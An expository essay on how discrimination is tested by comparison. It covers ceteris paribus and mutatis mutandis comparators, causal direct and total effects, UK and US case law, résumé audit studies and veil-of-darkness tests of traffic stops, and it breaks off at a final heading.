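# Changing Only the Protected Attribute: The Idealized Comparison in Tests for Discrimination

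## What a discrimination comparison is

In law, discrimination is usually a matter of comparison. To find out whether an employer, a lender or a university has treated someone worse because of her race or sex, lawyers and researchers compare her treatment with that of another person, real or imagined, who resembles her in the ways that matter to the decision but is of another race or the other sex. The result depends a good deal on who that other person is.

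*Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) gives an example. A university grants tenure, a permanent academic post, based only on a candidate's number of publications. It turns down Clara, who has published 12 papers, and she complains of sex discrimination. The university also turned down her colleague Mike, who has published 12 papers too, so compared with him Clara seems to have no case. But Clara is a mother. Suppose that motherhood measurably reduces the number of papers women in academia publish, and that fatherhood reduces men's number little or not at all. Then the right man to compare her with might be Vincent, who has 18 papers and has just received tenure. Compared with Vincent, Clara does have a case, even though her situation and the university's treatment of her are the same in both comparisons.

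Clara is the *complainant*, the person whose treatment is in question. Mike and Vincent are possible *comparators*, people whose treatment we might compare with hers. Sex is the *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which law or morality forbids certain differences in treatment; race, religion and disability are others. Pairing Clara with one man is a simplification, since a single refusal might be bad luck. Álvarez and Ruggieri liken this to testing a coin, which takes more than one throw. Real tests therefore estimate the success rates of people like the complainant and people like the comparator.

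### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Direct discrimination* is worse treatment because of the protected attribute itself. Under section 13 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, it occurs when, because of a protected characteristic, a person treats someone less favourably than he "treats or would treat others". The words "or would treat" allow comparison with an imagined person, so a woman can bring a claim even if no man has ever been in her position. Section 23 requires "no material difference" between the circumstances of the two cases. The nearest American term is *disparate treatment*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work, forbids employers to refuse to hire people, dismiss them or give them worse terms "because of" their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

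*Indirect discrimination*, close to what Americans call *disparate impact*, can happen without anyone looking at the attribute. It occurs when an employer applies the same rule to everybody, the rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and the employer has no adequate justification for it. The American doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The U.S. Supreme Court held that a practice is unlawful if it excludes Black workers and the employer cannot show that it is related to job performance, even if the employer never intended to discriminate. A tenure rule that counts only papers could plausibly face such a claim if women publish fewer of them because of childcare.

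The two wrongs differ most in what the decision-maker may offer as a defence. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, though the British Act allows a justification for age, and Title VII lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin (never by race) in the rare jobs that truly require it. For indirect discrimination, a defence is always available. A British employer can show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. An American employer can show that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", although the employee can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. Title VII expressly rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. So the university could defend its paper count by arguing that a tenured post consists of publishing,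 but it could not use that argument to defend asking women for more papers than men.

Disparate impact is under political and legal pressure in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race. Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion does not change Title VII and that employees can still sue. By October 2026 a case on disparate-impact liability was on its way to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

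Legislators have dropped or changed the ordinary comparator in a few places where it was awkward to apply. The *Equality Act* forbids an employer to treat a woman "unfavourably" because of her pregnancy or maternity leave, whereas section 13 uses "less favourably". She therefore needs no comparator, which is sensible because there is no pregnant man to compare her with. Title VII keeps a comparator for pregnancy but specifies that it must be other people "similar in their ability or inability to work".

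The complainant's comparison, whatever kind it is, rarely settles a case alone. Álvarez and Ruggieri write that in European law it supplies *prima facie* evidence, which is enough for a judge to presume discrimination unless the decision-maker rebuts it. The burden of proof then lies with the decision-maker.

### The tenure case as a causal graph

"The university refused Clara because she is a woman" is a causal claim. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) traces this causal reading through field experiments on employers, computer scientists' definitions of a fair algorithm, and a 2020 US Supreme Court decision on Title VII. The Court took the statute's "because of" to mean ordinary but-for causation, which means that the outcome would not have happened but for the person's sex. Many researchers therefore describe discrimination with the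 tools of causal modelling, and four of those tools are enough to follow the debate.

A *causal graph* is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The graph for Clara's case has three variables: the protected attribute A (her sex), her other features X (here, the number of papers) and the decision Y. An arrow runs from A to X if being a woman affects how much someone publishes. Another runs from X to Y because the university counts papers. A third would run directly from A to Y if the committee also took sex into account.

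A *structural equation* states how one variable gets its value from its causes and from background factors that nobody observes, such as talent, health and luck. A set of such equations is a *structural causal model*. Here is a toy one for the tenure case, in which every candidate has children, A is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and U stands for the background factors:

X = U − 6A

Y = tenure if X is at least 15, refusal otherwise

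The six papers are the difference between Clara and Vincent. The bar of 15 is invented, and any bar above 12 and up to 18 would fit the story equally well.

An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and leaves the other equations unchanged. Researchers write do(A = 0) for the intervention that makes the candidate a man. The equations for X and Y then give his papers and his result.

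A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened to one particular person, given what did happen to her. Computing it takes three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers Clara's U from her record. She is a woman with 12 papers, so in this model her U must be 18. Action sets A to 0, making Clara male. Prediction runs the equations forward with her own U and gives 18 papers and tenure, the same record as Vincent's. With real data, abduction yields a range of likely values for U, so the answer is a set of probabilities.

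The graph also shows why the comparisons with Mike and Vincent give different verdicts. The comparison with Mike tests the direct path from A to Y by changing Clara's sex while holding her papers at 12. The equation for Y does not contain A, so the university still refuses tenure, and the comparison finds no *direct effect* of sex on the decision. The comparison with Vincent changes her sex and lets the number of papers change too. The count rises to 18, and the university grants tenure. This comparison measures the *total effect*, which here runs entirely through X.

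Suppose instead that the committee required 20 papers from a woman and 15 from a man. A would then appear in the equation for Y, and a woman with 16 papers would fail where a man with 16 succeeded. Comparing men and women with equal records reveals this double standard only if they have between 15 and 19 papers. At 12 papers both candidates fail, so Mike's refusal alone could not have revealed it.

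Álvarez and Ruggieri match the path from A to Y with direct discrimination and the path through X with indirect discrimination. The match is rough. Under section 19 of the *Equality Act*, a claim of indirect discrimination depends on whether a rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify the rule. The complainant does not have to show that her sex caused her lower count, and a path through X that the employer can justify is lawful. Still, the match helps explain why, in the tenure story, Mike is good evidence against a claim that the university held Clara's sex against her but does not answer a claim that its rule disadvantages mothers.

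### How many papers does motherhood cost?

Vincent is a fair comparator only if the arrow from A to X exists and is about as large as assumed in the example. The example draws on *The unequal impact of parenthood in academia* (Morgan, Way and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 3,064 tenure-track faculty in computer science, history and business departments in the United States and Canada and linked their answers to their publication records. Mothers' yearly output fell by 17 to 48 per cent just after the first birth, depending on the field, while fathers' output generally did not fall. From five years before their first assistant professorship to ten years after it, mothers produced 74 to 83 per cent as many papers as fathers. At those ratios, Clara's 12 papers are equivalent to roughly 14 to 16 for a father. The gap was narrower among people who had their first child after 2000, and the effect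 on long-run publication rates was unclear.

Danish population registers give a larger figure. Cairo, Ivandić and colleagues (2026), in *Parenthood and the Career Ladder*, followed 13,347 people who had a first child after starting a PhD. Men's and women's careers ran in parallel until the birth. Eight years later, mothers were publishing about 31 per cent less per year than fathers, whose output parenthood had not affected. Applied to Clara, that gap gives a male counterpart with 17 papers, almost as many as Vincent. But the sample includes women who had left academia, and Clara is still in it. Among people who already held a university job the year before the birth, the gap was 21 per cent, which gives about 15 papers. These are yearly rates, so applying them to a career total is approximate at best. Cairo and colleagues also found that mothers were 23 per cent less likely than fathers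 to have tenure. This was mainly because they had left the profession, and lower output explained only a small part, so sex affects tenure through more than the number of papers.

Other evidence casts doubt on any single figure. In *Parenthood and care in academia*, Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues (2026) pooled earlier studies in five small meta-analyses, one of them comparing mothers with fathers. Every pooled difference in publications was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the studies disagreed so widely that they consider the averages uninformative. They do not conclude that parenthood has no effect. The Danish study seems the better guide to whether an effect exists in its own setting, since it tracks the same people before and after a birth, but nobody can take a penalty of six papers from this literature and treat it as known in Clara's case.

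The uncertainty matters to her claim. We know only that 12 papers are too few and 18 are enough. If the male Clara would have had 15, we can't tell whether he would have met the threshold. If motherhood had not reduced the number of papers she wrote, he would have had 12, and the man to compare her with would be Mike after all.

### Two comparators

Mike is what Álvarez and Ruggieri call the *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") comparator, because he differs from the complainant only in the protected attribute. Vincent is the *mutatis mutandis* ("with the appropriate adjustments being made") comparator, whose other features also differ so as to remove the effects of the protected attribute on them. The two comparators are the same when the attribute does not influence the other features. Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that choosing either man involves a judgement about what makes two people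 similar, which no data can settle. They do not claim that Mike is the wrong choice or that Vincent is a better one.

The ceteris paribus comparator is the standard one, but why hold X fixed when changing A might change it? If being a woman helped to produce Clara's record, is a man with exactly the same record a realistic counterpart for her? And if he is not, when are the tests that rely on him still useful?

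## Why the standard comparison changes only one attribute

The argument for choosing Mike starts from equal treatment. In *Lewis v. City of Union City* (2019), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, defined discrimination as "treating like cases differently" and added that treating different cases differently is not discrimination. When the university gives tenure to Vincent, who has 18 papers, and refuses it to Clara, who has 12, it treats two different cases differently. We can't tell from that alone whether her sex counted against her. To make the cases alike, we have to remove every difference between them except the one whose influence is in dispute.

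The comparison also has a practical purpose, because employers almost never admit to discriminating. *Discrimination by Comparison* (Goldberg, 2011) describes the comparator as a shortcut for detecting a motive that nobody can observe, because it reduces the number of likely explanations for what the employer did. The Eleventh Circuit gave the example of a qualified minority employee who loses her job. Perhaps she was always late or had a foul mouth. If a white colleague was just as late and foul-mouthed but kept his job, lateness and swearing no longer explain why she lost hers.

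This is the logic of a controlled experiment. A chemist who wants to know what a catalyst does runs the reaction with and without it and changes nothing else. The ideal test of the tenure committee would repeat its meeting with Clara as a man, since, as Álvarez and Ruggieri remark, nobody is more similar to a person than that same person. Because nobody can repeat the meeting, tests use comparators instead. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects this model of discrimination but shows how widely social scientists accept it. She quotes a 2004 National Research Council report, according to which measuring discrimination requires working out what would have happened to a nonwhite person "if he or she had been white".

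Holding the record fixed also separates what the committee did from what happened to Clara before her case reached it. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who introduced the do( ) notation, illustrates the distinction with a medical example in his 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects*. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots too. Where many women would otherwise become pregnant, the pill could reduce the total number of clots even though it causes some directly. Its overall effect therefore varies from one society to another, while its effect with pregnancy held fixed depends on the pill itself and carries over between societies.

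The direct effect of sex on tenure likewise depends on how the committee decides. The total effect also depends on who looks after the children, so it would shrink if fathers did more of the childcare, even if the committee changed nothing. People who think an employer should answer for its own decisions but not for the whole history that shaped its applicants have a reason to prefer the direct effect.

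This reason is weaker if the employer is partly responsible for the history. Suppose the university gives women heavier teaching loads, and they write fewer papers as a result. A test of the tenure decision that compares Clara with a man who has the same number of papers would not reveal the unequal loads, though she could complain about them separately.

### The same idea in two courts

Pearl took his legal standard from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel Corporation* (1996), an opinion by the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court. Cathy Carson, who was white, lost her job during her probationary period. Her supervisor and her replacement were also white, and the trial court thought that the replacement's race prevented her from making even a preliminary case of race discrimination. The appeals court disagreed. It wrote that the central question is whether the employer would have done the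 same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had remained the same".

The court illustrated this with a hypothetical employer that keeps Black workers only if they rank in the top quarter of its staff but keeps white workers who rank in the top half. A Black worker at the 60th percentile loses his job while white workers at the same rank keep theirs. That is discrimination, and the employer can't undo it by hiring another Black worker later. Carson lost her own case. She argued that a Black colleague deserved dismissal more than she did, but the court replied that it had to decide whether race was the real reason for her dismissal, not whether the company had chosen the right person.

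*Carson* seems to matter more to causal modellers than to lawyers. According to Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), legal scholars do not see it as a major decision. *Carson* is an American case, but British law had a similar rule long before the *Equality Act 2010*. In *Shamoon v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (2003), Lord Nicholls explained in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that the circumstances of the woman and the man must be the same in all material respects, "gender apart".

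Shamoon was a chief inspector in the Northern Irish police. After complaints about how she carried out staff appraisals, her superior took that duty away from her. Two male chief inspectors kept theirs, but nobody had complained about them. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the ruling held that the employment tribunal was wrong to use the two men as comparators, and that the law allows a hypothetical comparison when no suitable real person exists. In this case, the comparator was an imaginary male chief inspector who had attracted similar complaints. Personnel Today's *Lords set the standard for sex discrimination claims* (2003) reported that Shamoon lost for lack of evidence that her sex was the reason for her treatment.

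### The comparison as a formula

Álvarez and Ruggieri put the standard comparison into two definitions. Write x_i for the complainant's other features and a_i for her protected attribute. A ceteris paribus comparator is any profile i′, real or invented, that satisfies

d(x_i, x_i′) ≤ ε and a_i ≠ a_i′

The distance d measures how different two sets of features are, and ε (epsilon) is the largest difference the tester will accept. For the tenure case, d could be the difference in the number of papers. With ε = 0, only men with exactly 12 papers are comparators for Clara. With ε = 1, men with 11 or 13 also qualify, which gives the tester more comparators but a looser match. The distance does not depend on A, so a paper counts the same whoever wrote it.

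The tester then compares the two chances of success:

δ = P(tenure | x_i′, a_i′) − P(tenure | x_i, a_i)

If men with about Clara's record get tenure 40 per cent of the time and women with that record 25 per cent, δ is 0.15. A university that may base its decisions only on X ought to give people with the same X the same chance. A gap too large to be luck suggests that something other than X affected the result.

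That something need not be sex. Suppose the committee also reads letters of reference, the tester has no record of them, and referees write warmer letters for men. Then δ includes the effect of the letters. What the tester wants is the effect of an intervention, and Pearl's *controlled direct effect* expresses it. With A = 1 for a woman and A = 0 for a man, as before, the effect at record x is

CDE(x) = P(tenure | do(A = 0, X = x)) − P(tenure | do(A = 1, X = x))

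The difference δ equals this quantity only if ε is zero or negligible and nothing else that influences the committee differs between men and women with the same record. An experiment can avoid this problem. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) considers a hiring committee that receives no clue about an applicant's sex, or receives a false, fixed or random one. Without an experiment, a researcher has to estimate the effect from past decisions and hope that X includes everything important.

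The *total effect* has a simpler formula, because the tester sets only the attribute:

TE = P(tenure | do(A = 0)) − P(tenure | do(A = 1))

Here X takes whatever value it would have had. For Clara in the original toy model, the total effect is 1 and the controlled direct effect is zero at every record.

The controlled direct effect can vary with x. Pearl points out that in a linear system it is the same wherever the tester holds the other variables, but a tenure bar is not linear. That is why the double standard, 20 papers for women and 15 for men, showed up at 16 papers but not at 12. (Pearl also defined a "natural" direct effect, which leaves each person's record as it actually is and averages over the group.)

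It is tempting to think of the total effect as the direct effect plus the effect that runs through X. *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) models direct discrimination as the effect carried by the single arrow from attribute to decision, and warns that it may have no linear connection with indirect discrimination. The toy model shows how badly addition can fail. Keep the double standard and the motherhood penalty of six papers:

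- Change only Clara's sex, and the committee refuses a man with 12 papers.
- Change only her papers, and it refuses a woman with 18.
- Change both, and it gives tenure to a man with 18.

Each effect is zero on its own, but the total effect is 1. A tester who found no effect along the direct path at Clara's own record would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to motherhood.

### Alike in which respects?

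Real people never match exactly. The US Eleventh Circuit acknowledged this in *Lewis*, and it dropped its earlier requirement that comparators be "nearly identical" because some courts might take the phrase literally. In the states that court covers, a complainant who relies on a comparator to raise a presumption of discrimination must now show that the two were "similarly situated in all material respects". Normally this means that the comparator did much the same thing, under the same policy and supervisor, and had a similar work history.

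The judges agreed on those words but disagreed about how they applied to the case. Jacqueline Lewis was a Black detective with a heart condition. Her police department required officers to take a Taser shock in training, her doctor advised against it, and the city dismissed her after 21 days of leave. Two white male officers who had failed fitness tests got much longer. One had up to 90 days to pass, and the other stayed on leave for 449 days. The majority rejected both men as comparators because the city had put them on leave years after Lewis, under a different policy, and for problems they might be able to fix, whereas her condition was chronic. Three dissenting judges replied that the city had considered all three officers physically unfit for duty, which made their cases similar enough to compare.

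The same court has since limited the consequences of lacking a close comparator. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Johnson v. Miami-Dade County* (2026), a Black police officer named ten colleagues as comparators, but none had a disciplinary record as long as his. He therefore lost the presumption of discrimination, but the court held that judges must still weigh imperfect comparisons along with the other evidence. He had no other evidence and lost the case. British judges also argue over how close a comparator must be. Malik and Singh, in *Close—but close enough?*, report a substantial number of appeal decisions on comparators in 2025.

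These disputes are hard to settle because no fact about two people makes them alike in general. Álvarez and Ruggieri trace the point to the legal scholar Peter Westen, who argued in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) that equality is a circular idea. "Treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone decides which likenesses count, and they need a standard other than equality to decide. We can't use the principle alone to decide whether Clara is like Mike, who has as many papers, or like Vincent, who (if the motherhood penalty is real) has shown as much ability to produce them. Kohler-Hausmann makes the same complaint about the US Constitution's promise of "equal protection of the laws", which she thinks nobody can apply without an independent account of what equal protection means.

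In the formula, someone must choose which features to include in X and how much each should count in d. Álvarez and Ruggieri conclude that nobody can honestly present a discrimination test as unbiased. Sometimes Parliament has made the choice itself. Section 23 of the *Equality Act* includes a person's abilities among the relevant circumstances when the claim is about disability, so a disabled worker's comparator is someone with the same abilities and without the disability. When the claim is about sexual orientation, the fact that one person is married and the other is in a civil partnership is not a material difference. Both rules reflect Parliament's decisions about what an employer may take into account, and neither follows from the idea of equality.

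The obvious reply to Westen is that a test of direct discrimination can use the employer's own standard. The university says it counts papers, so the tester holds papers fixed and checks whether the committee counts them the same way for women and men. I think this reply is partly right.

If the comparison holds fixed the features the employer says it considers, the tester can check how the employer applies its standard without having to approve of that standard. But this lets the employer define the comparison, and an employer trying to hide discrimination can always name another feature that distinguishes the complainant.

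Lord Nicholls saw a related difficulty in *Shamoon*. The complaints against Shamoon were a material difference only if they were the reason she lost her duties. If her superior had acted for some other reason, the two men might have been proper comparators. A tribunal may therefore need to know why the employer acted before it can choose a comparator, even though the comparison is meant to help it find that out. Lord Nicholls thought tribunals could often avoid this problem by treating the comparison and the reason as a single question.

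### When two reasons are each enough

The but-for test, which the Supreme Court applied to Title VII in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), works well when only one thing prevents Clara from getting tenure. But suppose the committee has two rules, a public one that excludes anyone with fewer than 15 papers and a secret one that excludes every woman.

Clara, with 12 papers, fails under both. The committee would also have refused a man with 12 papers, and it would have refused her even if she had 18. By the but-for test, then, neither her sex nor her record caused the refusal. That can't be right, because together they fully explain it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and it is a standard objection to defining causes by what would have happened without them.

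A tester can partly overcome this problem by varying the record as well. In this example, the controlled direct effect is 0 at 12 papers and 1 at 18, so comparing men and women with longer records would expose the secret rule. That comparison would not show that Clara was denied tenure because of the rule, and she would have been denied tenure even without the rule.

Another solution is to look at how the committee handled Clara's application instead of the result. The committee counts a man's papers before it decides, but a woman's papers cannot help her, however many she has. If we describe her treatment this way, changing only Clara's sex does change it, even though she gets the same letter.

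American law has a partial answer. Since 1991, a complainant has been able to establish a Title VII violation by showing that sex was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors also motivated it. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it has still violated the law, but the court cannot award damages or order it to hire or promote the complainant. So Clara could obtain a ruling that the university broke the law, and perhaps an order to stop, but not the post. It seems reasonable to use the but-for test to decide what she lost and a weaker test to decide whether the university did wrong.

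### Is a counterfactual difference necessary?

Some philosophers think the comparison should be part of the concept of discrimination. Michele Loi, Francesco Nappo and Eleonora Viganò argue in *How I Would Have Been Differently Treated* (2023) that an act discriminates against someone only if that person would have been treated differently if their protected attribute had been different. They propose this as a necessary condition, so an act that meets it might still not be discrimination. They defend the condition against two well-known accounts of discrimination that do not include it.

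Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's account concerns disadvantageous treatment that we can suitably explain by a person's membership of a *socially salient group*, meaning a group that matters to how people deal with one another in many areas of life. Loi, Nappo and Viganò object that this counts some acts as discriminatory that are not. Deborah Hellman's account concerns when drawing distinctions between people is wrong. She holds that it is wrong when it demeans some of them, meaning that it treats them as having lower moral worth, and that whether it does so depends on the act's social meaning. Loi, Nappo and Viganò object that her account cannot explain enough without a counterfactual condition.

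Goldberg cites American harassment cases in which courts rejected claims of sex discrimination because the supervisor was equally offensive to men and women. The counterfactual condition appears to support those rulings, since a male employee would have heard the same remarks. Hellman's account allows the opposite conclusion, because the same remark might demean a woman but only annoy a man.

The committee with two rules is a harder case for the condition. Its ban on women demeans women, and Clara's sex is enough to explain why the committee refused her, yet a man with her record would have received the same letter. Loi, Nappo and Viganò could reply that the treatment includes how the committee handled her file, in which case the condition holds. Without that reply, the condition looks false for individual results. It is much more plausible for rules and procedures. If changing people's sex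 would never alter how a committee treated anyone, whatever their record, it is hard to see how that committee could be discriminating directly.

Even if the condition is correct, it gives no reason to prefer Mike to Vincent. Loi, Nappo and Viganò develop it from *counterfactual fairness*, a standard for algorithms that changes the protected attribute and lets the features it influences change too. Whether the university would have treated a male Clara differently still depends on whether he has 12 papers or 18.

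## Paired tests of human decision-makers

Nobody can test the tenure committee with a male version of Clara, because its members know her. An employer who first meets applicants on paper is easier to test, because a researcher can write the applications. An *audit study* is a field experiment in which researchers send matched applicants, or matched applications, to real decision-makers and compare the responses. The matched applications differ in a sign of a protected attribute, usually the name, and are otherwise equivalent. Audit studies therefore use comparators like Mike, who has the same record as the complainant, and never comparators like Vincent.

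### A résumé study, step by step

In the classic résumé study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent résumés from invented applicants in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers and counted how often employers called back to arrange an interview.

The researchers first built the applications from real résumés on two job-search websites. They removed the names and contact details, then sorted the résumés into better and worse ones before assigning race. To protect the original owners, they used the Boston résumés in Chicago and the Chicago ones in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones. They added extras such as a certificate or a foreign language to the better résumés, but never gave one résumé all the extras, in case the applicant looked overqualified.

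The researchers searched the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 for first names that were much more common in one race than in the other. Because birth records don't show what race an employer would infer from a name, they also asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but not recognised as such by many people. Among the names they kept, everyone took Latonya to be Black, but only about two-thirds took Neil or Brendan to be white. Employers who don't infer an applicant's race from the name have no racial reason to treat that applicant differently, so using names that people don't reliably associate with a race probably makes the measured gap too small.

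The third step was to assign the names at random. For most advertisements, the researchers picked four suitable résumés, two better and two worse, and randomly chose one from each pair to get a Black name. The same résumé therefore went out sometimes as Emily's and sometimes as Lakisha's. This solves the problem of the warmer reference letters in the tenure example, because chance alone decides which name goes with which record.

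The researchers faxed the résumés. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail number, which helped them match every call to an application.

They sent 4,870 résumés, half with each kind of name, in reply to more than 1,300 advertisements. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would. In the notation of the previous section, the gap of 3.2 percentage points estimates the controlled direct effect of the name, averaged over the résumés they sent.

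Detecting this takes thousands of applications. Employers called none of the applicants for 83 per cent of the advertisements. They favoured the white names for 8.4 per cent and the Black names for 3.5 per cent, and some of the results in each direction must be due to chance.

The résumé experiment also measured callbacks rather than job offers. It sent résumés only in response to newspaper advertisements, so it left out employers who hire through friends and relatives.

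### Testing particular companies

Bertrand and Mullainathan measured discrimination across a labour market, but testing a particular employer requires sending it many applications. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters did this with 108 large companies. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, with every job in a different county, and to send eight applications per job, four with distinctively Black names and four with distinctively white ones. They sent 83,643 applications in total.

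Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names. The gap is 9 per cent of the Black contact rate, compared with 50 per cent in the older study and 36 per cent in a meta-analysis that Kline and colleagues cite. In percentage points, the gaps in the two studies are fairly close, at about 2 and 3. These companies contacted about three times as large a share of applicants as the employers in Boston and Chicago did, so a similar gap in points is a much smaller proportion of the contact rate, and the smaller proportion does not show that discrimination has nearly vanished.

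The average also concealed large differences between companies. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, using a method that should be wrong about roughly one of them. The average gap between men and women was close to zero only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

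Heckman (1998) objected in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits sample the average firm, while the level of discrimination in a market depends on the marginal one. If Black workers can avoid the firms that discriminate and find equally good jobs at others, a gap in callbacks overstates the economic harm to them. Kline and colleagues' finding that discrimination is concentrated in particular firms makes such avoidance more plausible, at least where there are enough other jobs. But the objection concerns economic harm, and a company that rejects people because of their race discriminates directly even if they all find work elsewhere.

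Kline and colleagues describe what they measured as disparate treatment, whatever the employer's motive. They are less sure how a court would treat this evidence, and doubt that audit statistics would always be enough to win a case. They suggest that regulators use such results to decide which companies to investigate.

### Sending people instead of paper

Some audits send actors to apply in person. Because the actors attend interviews, the researcher can see who gets an offer, which a résumé study can't show. According to Bertrand and Mullainathan, minority actors in these studies have generally been less likely to get a second interview, and less likely to get the job if they got one.

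The comparison requires two people who seem identical to an employer except for race. Researchers match the actors on height, weight, age, dialect, clothes and hairstyle, then train them for several days to interview in the same way. But nobody can match two people on everything, and the remaining differences may affect the employer's decision more than they would between ordinary applicants. If two candidates have the same degree, experience and manner, a slightly warmer smile may be the only difference an employer can use to choose between them. Heckman and the economist Peter Siegelman showed that matching people closely on most characteristics can in this way increase the bias from the few left unmatched.

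The actors also know what the study is for. In one American project, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination. An actor who expects a hostile interview may behave a little differently, and one who doesn't need the job has less reason to hide his opinions. Because actors are expensive, researchers can afford only a few pairs, and one badly matched pair can determine the result. Researchers have largely switched to sending résumés because this avoids most of these problems, even though they can no longer measure who gets a job offer.

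### Hiding race instead of changing it

Neither method suits police stops, and choosing a comparison group for the stopped drivers is also hard. In Oakland, California, 56 per cent of the drivers police stopped were Black, compared with 35 per cent of residents. But residents and drivers are different populations, and racial groups may differ in how much they drive, how they drive and how many police officers they pass.

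Grogger and Ridgeway (2006), in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops*, used what they called the "veil of darkness" to avoid the problem. Police can see a driver's race less easily after dark, so if they use race to decide whom to stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in darkness.

People of different races tend to work different hours, so the mix of drivers on the road differs between day and night. Grogger and Ridgeway therefore compared stops at the same time on the clock, concentrating on the hours between about 5 and 9 p.m., when it is light in summer and dark in winter. Suppose Black drivers are half of those stopped at 6.30 on dark evenings and 60 per cent on light ones. The odds that a stopped driver is Black are then 1 to 1 in the dark and 1.5 to 1 in the light. That would suggest profiling, provided that who is on the road, how they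 drive and where the police patrol do not change with the light.

This test changes whether the decision-maker can see a person's race, without changing the person's race or any sign of it. In spirit, the comparison still holds all else equal.

Grogger and Ridgeway applied the test to 7,607 stops that Oakland police recorded in the second half of 2003, and found little evidence of profiling. However, a monitoring team estimated that officers had failed to report as many as 70 per cent of stops in the early months. This need not invalidate the test, even if officers report stops of Black drivers less often than stops of white drivers. If the ratio between the two reporting rates is the same in daylight and darkness, it cancels out when we compare the odds.

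Other problems are harder to remove. Streetlights can let officers see drivers after dark. When Horrace and Rohlin (2016), in *How Dark is Dark?*, added the positions of streetlights to data from Syracuse, New York, their results moved towards finding profiling of Black drivers. Drivers may also react to the police. Ross, Ross and Kalinowski (2017), in *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Veil of Darkness Tests for Racial Profiling*, noted that several well-known applications of the test had found *reverse* discrimination in cities with a reputation for targeting minorities. If Black drivers expect profiling and drive more carefully in daylight, when officers can see them, their share of daylight stops may fall even though the police are discriminating. In their model, the test can't distinguish discrimination from reverse discrimination.

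Darkness could also mislead in the other direction, because it hides more than race. If police look for battered cars, and Black drivers are poorer on average and more likely to drive them, the Black share of stops would fall after dark even if officers ignored race.

The test has nevertheless produced positive results. Ankney reports in *5-Year Study Shows Police Stop Black Drivers Less Often at Night* that Stanford University researchers analysed 95 million traffic stop records and found that police were much less likely to stop Black people after sunset.

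### Names and social class

The day and night test has to worry about what else darkness hides. A résumé study has to worry about what else a name reveals. Lakisha and Emily may suggest different races, but they may also suggest different kinds of family. If employers are reacting to class, the researcher has changed two things and credited the result to one. (Whether a name is part of race, a sign of it or only a cue to how people perceive it is a further question.)

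Bertrand and Mullainathan's own data show that the worry is reasonable. Among girls born in Massachusetts between 1970 and 1986, 83.9 per cent of white girls and 70.2 per cent of Black girls had a mother who had finished high school, a gap of almost 14 points. Among girls with the names used in the experiment, the figures were 91.7 and 61.0 per cent, a gap of more than 30 points. The girls' names therefore exaggerated the class difference between the races, and the boys' names did so less strongly.

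Within each race, names associated with better-educated mothers did not get more callbacks, though they should have if class explained the gap between races. Employers called back 9.1 per cent of the Latonyas and 2.2 per cent of the Aishas, though only 31 per cent of real Latonyas had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 77 per cent of real Aishas. In all four groups of names, the correlation between mother's education and callbacks was negative, though never statistically significant. A good address also didn't help Black names more than white ones, though we might expect it to if employers were worried about an applicant's background and the address reassured them.

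This reply is weaker than it looks because there were only nine names in each group and about 70 résumés for each male name, so chance could easily have hidden a real pattern. Any effect of class would also depend on the class employers imagine, which birth certificates do not record, and employers may not know that Aishas tend to have better-educated mothers than Latonyas.

The larger study helps with the first difficulty. Kline and colleagues cite research by Fryer and Levitt (2004) and by Gaddis (2017) on how family background varies among distinctive names. They added ten first names to each group of nine, mostly from North Carolina speeding tickets, and had roughly 1,100 applications per first name. They tested whether contact rates among names of the same race and sex differed by more than chance would explain, and could not show that they did. If the particular associations of each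 name mattered much, some names should have had clearly different contact rates.

Neither test rules out that employers assume all Black applicants, whatever their names, come from poorer families. An employer who assumes this is inferring class from race. Economists call this *statistical discrimination*, which means judging an individual by a group's supposed average, and American law treats it like any other discrimination. Class would confound a résumé study only if the names made employers assume a lower class than they assume for Black applicants in general. On present evidence, that may explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain most of it.

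### When the unseen qualities vary more in one group

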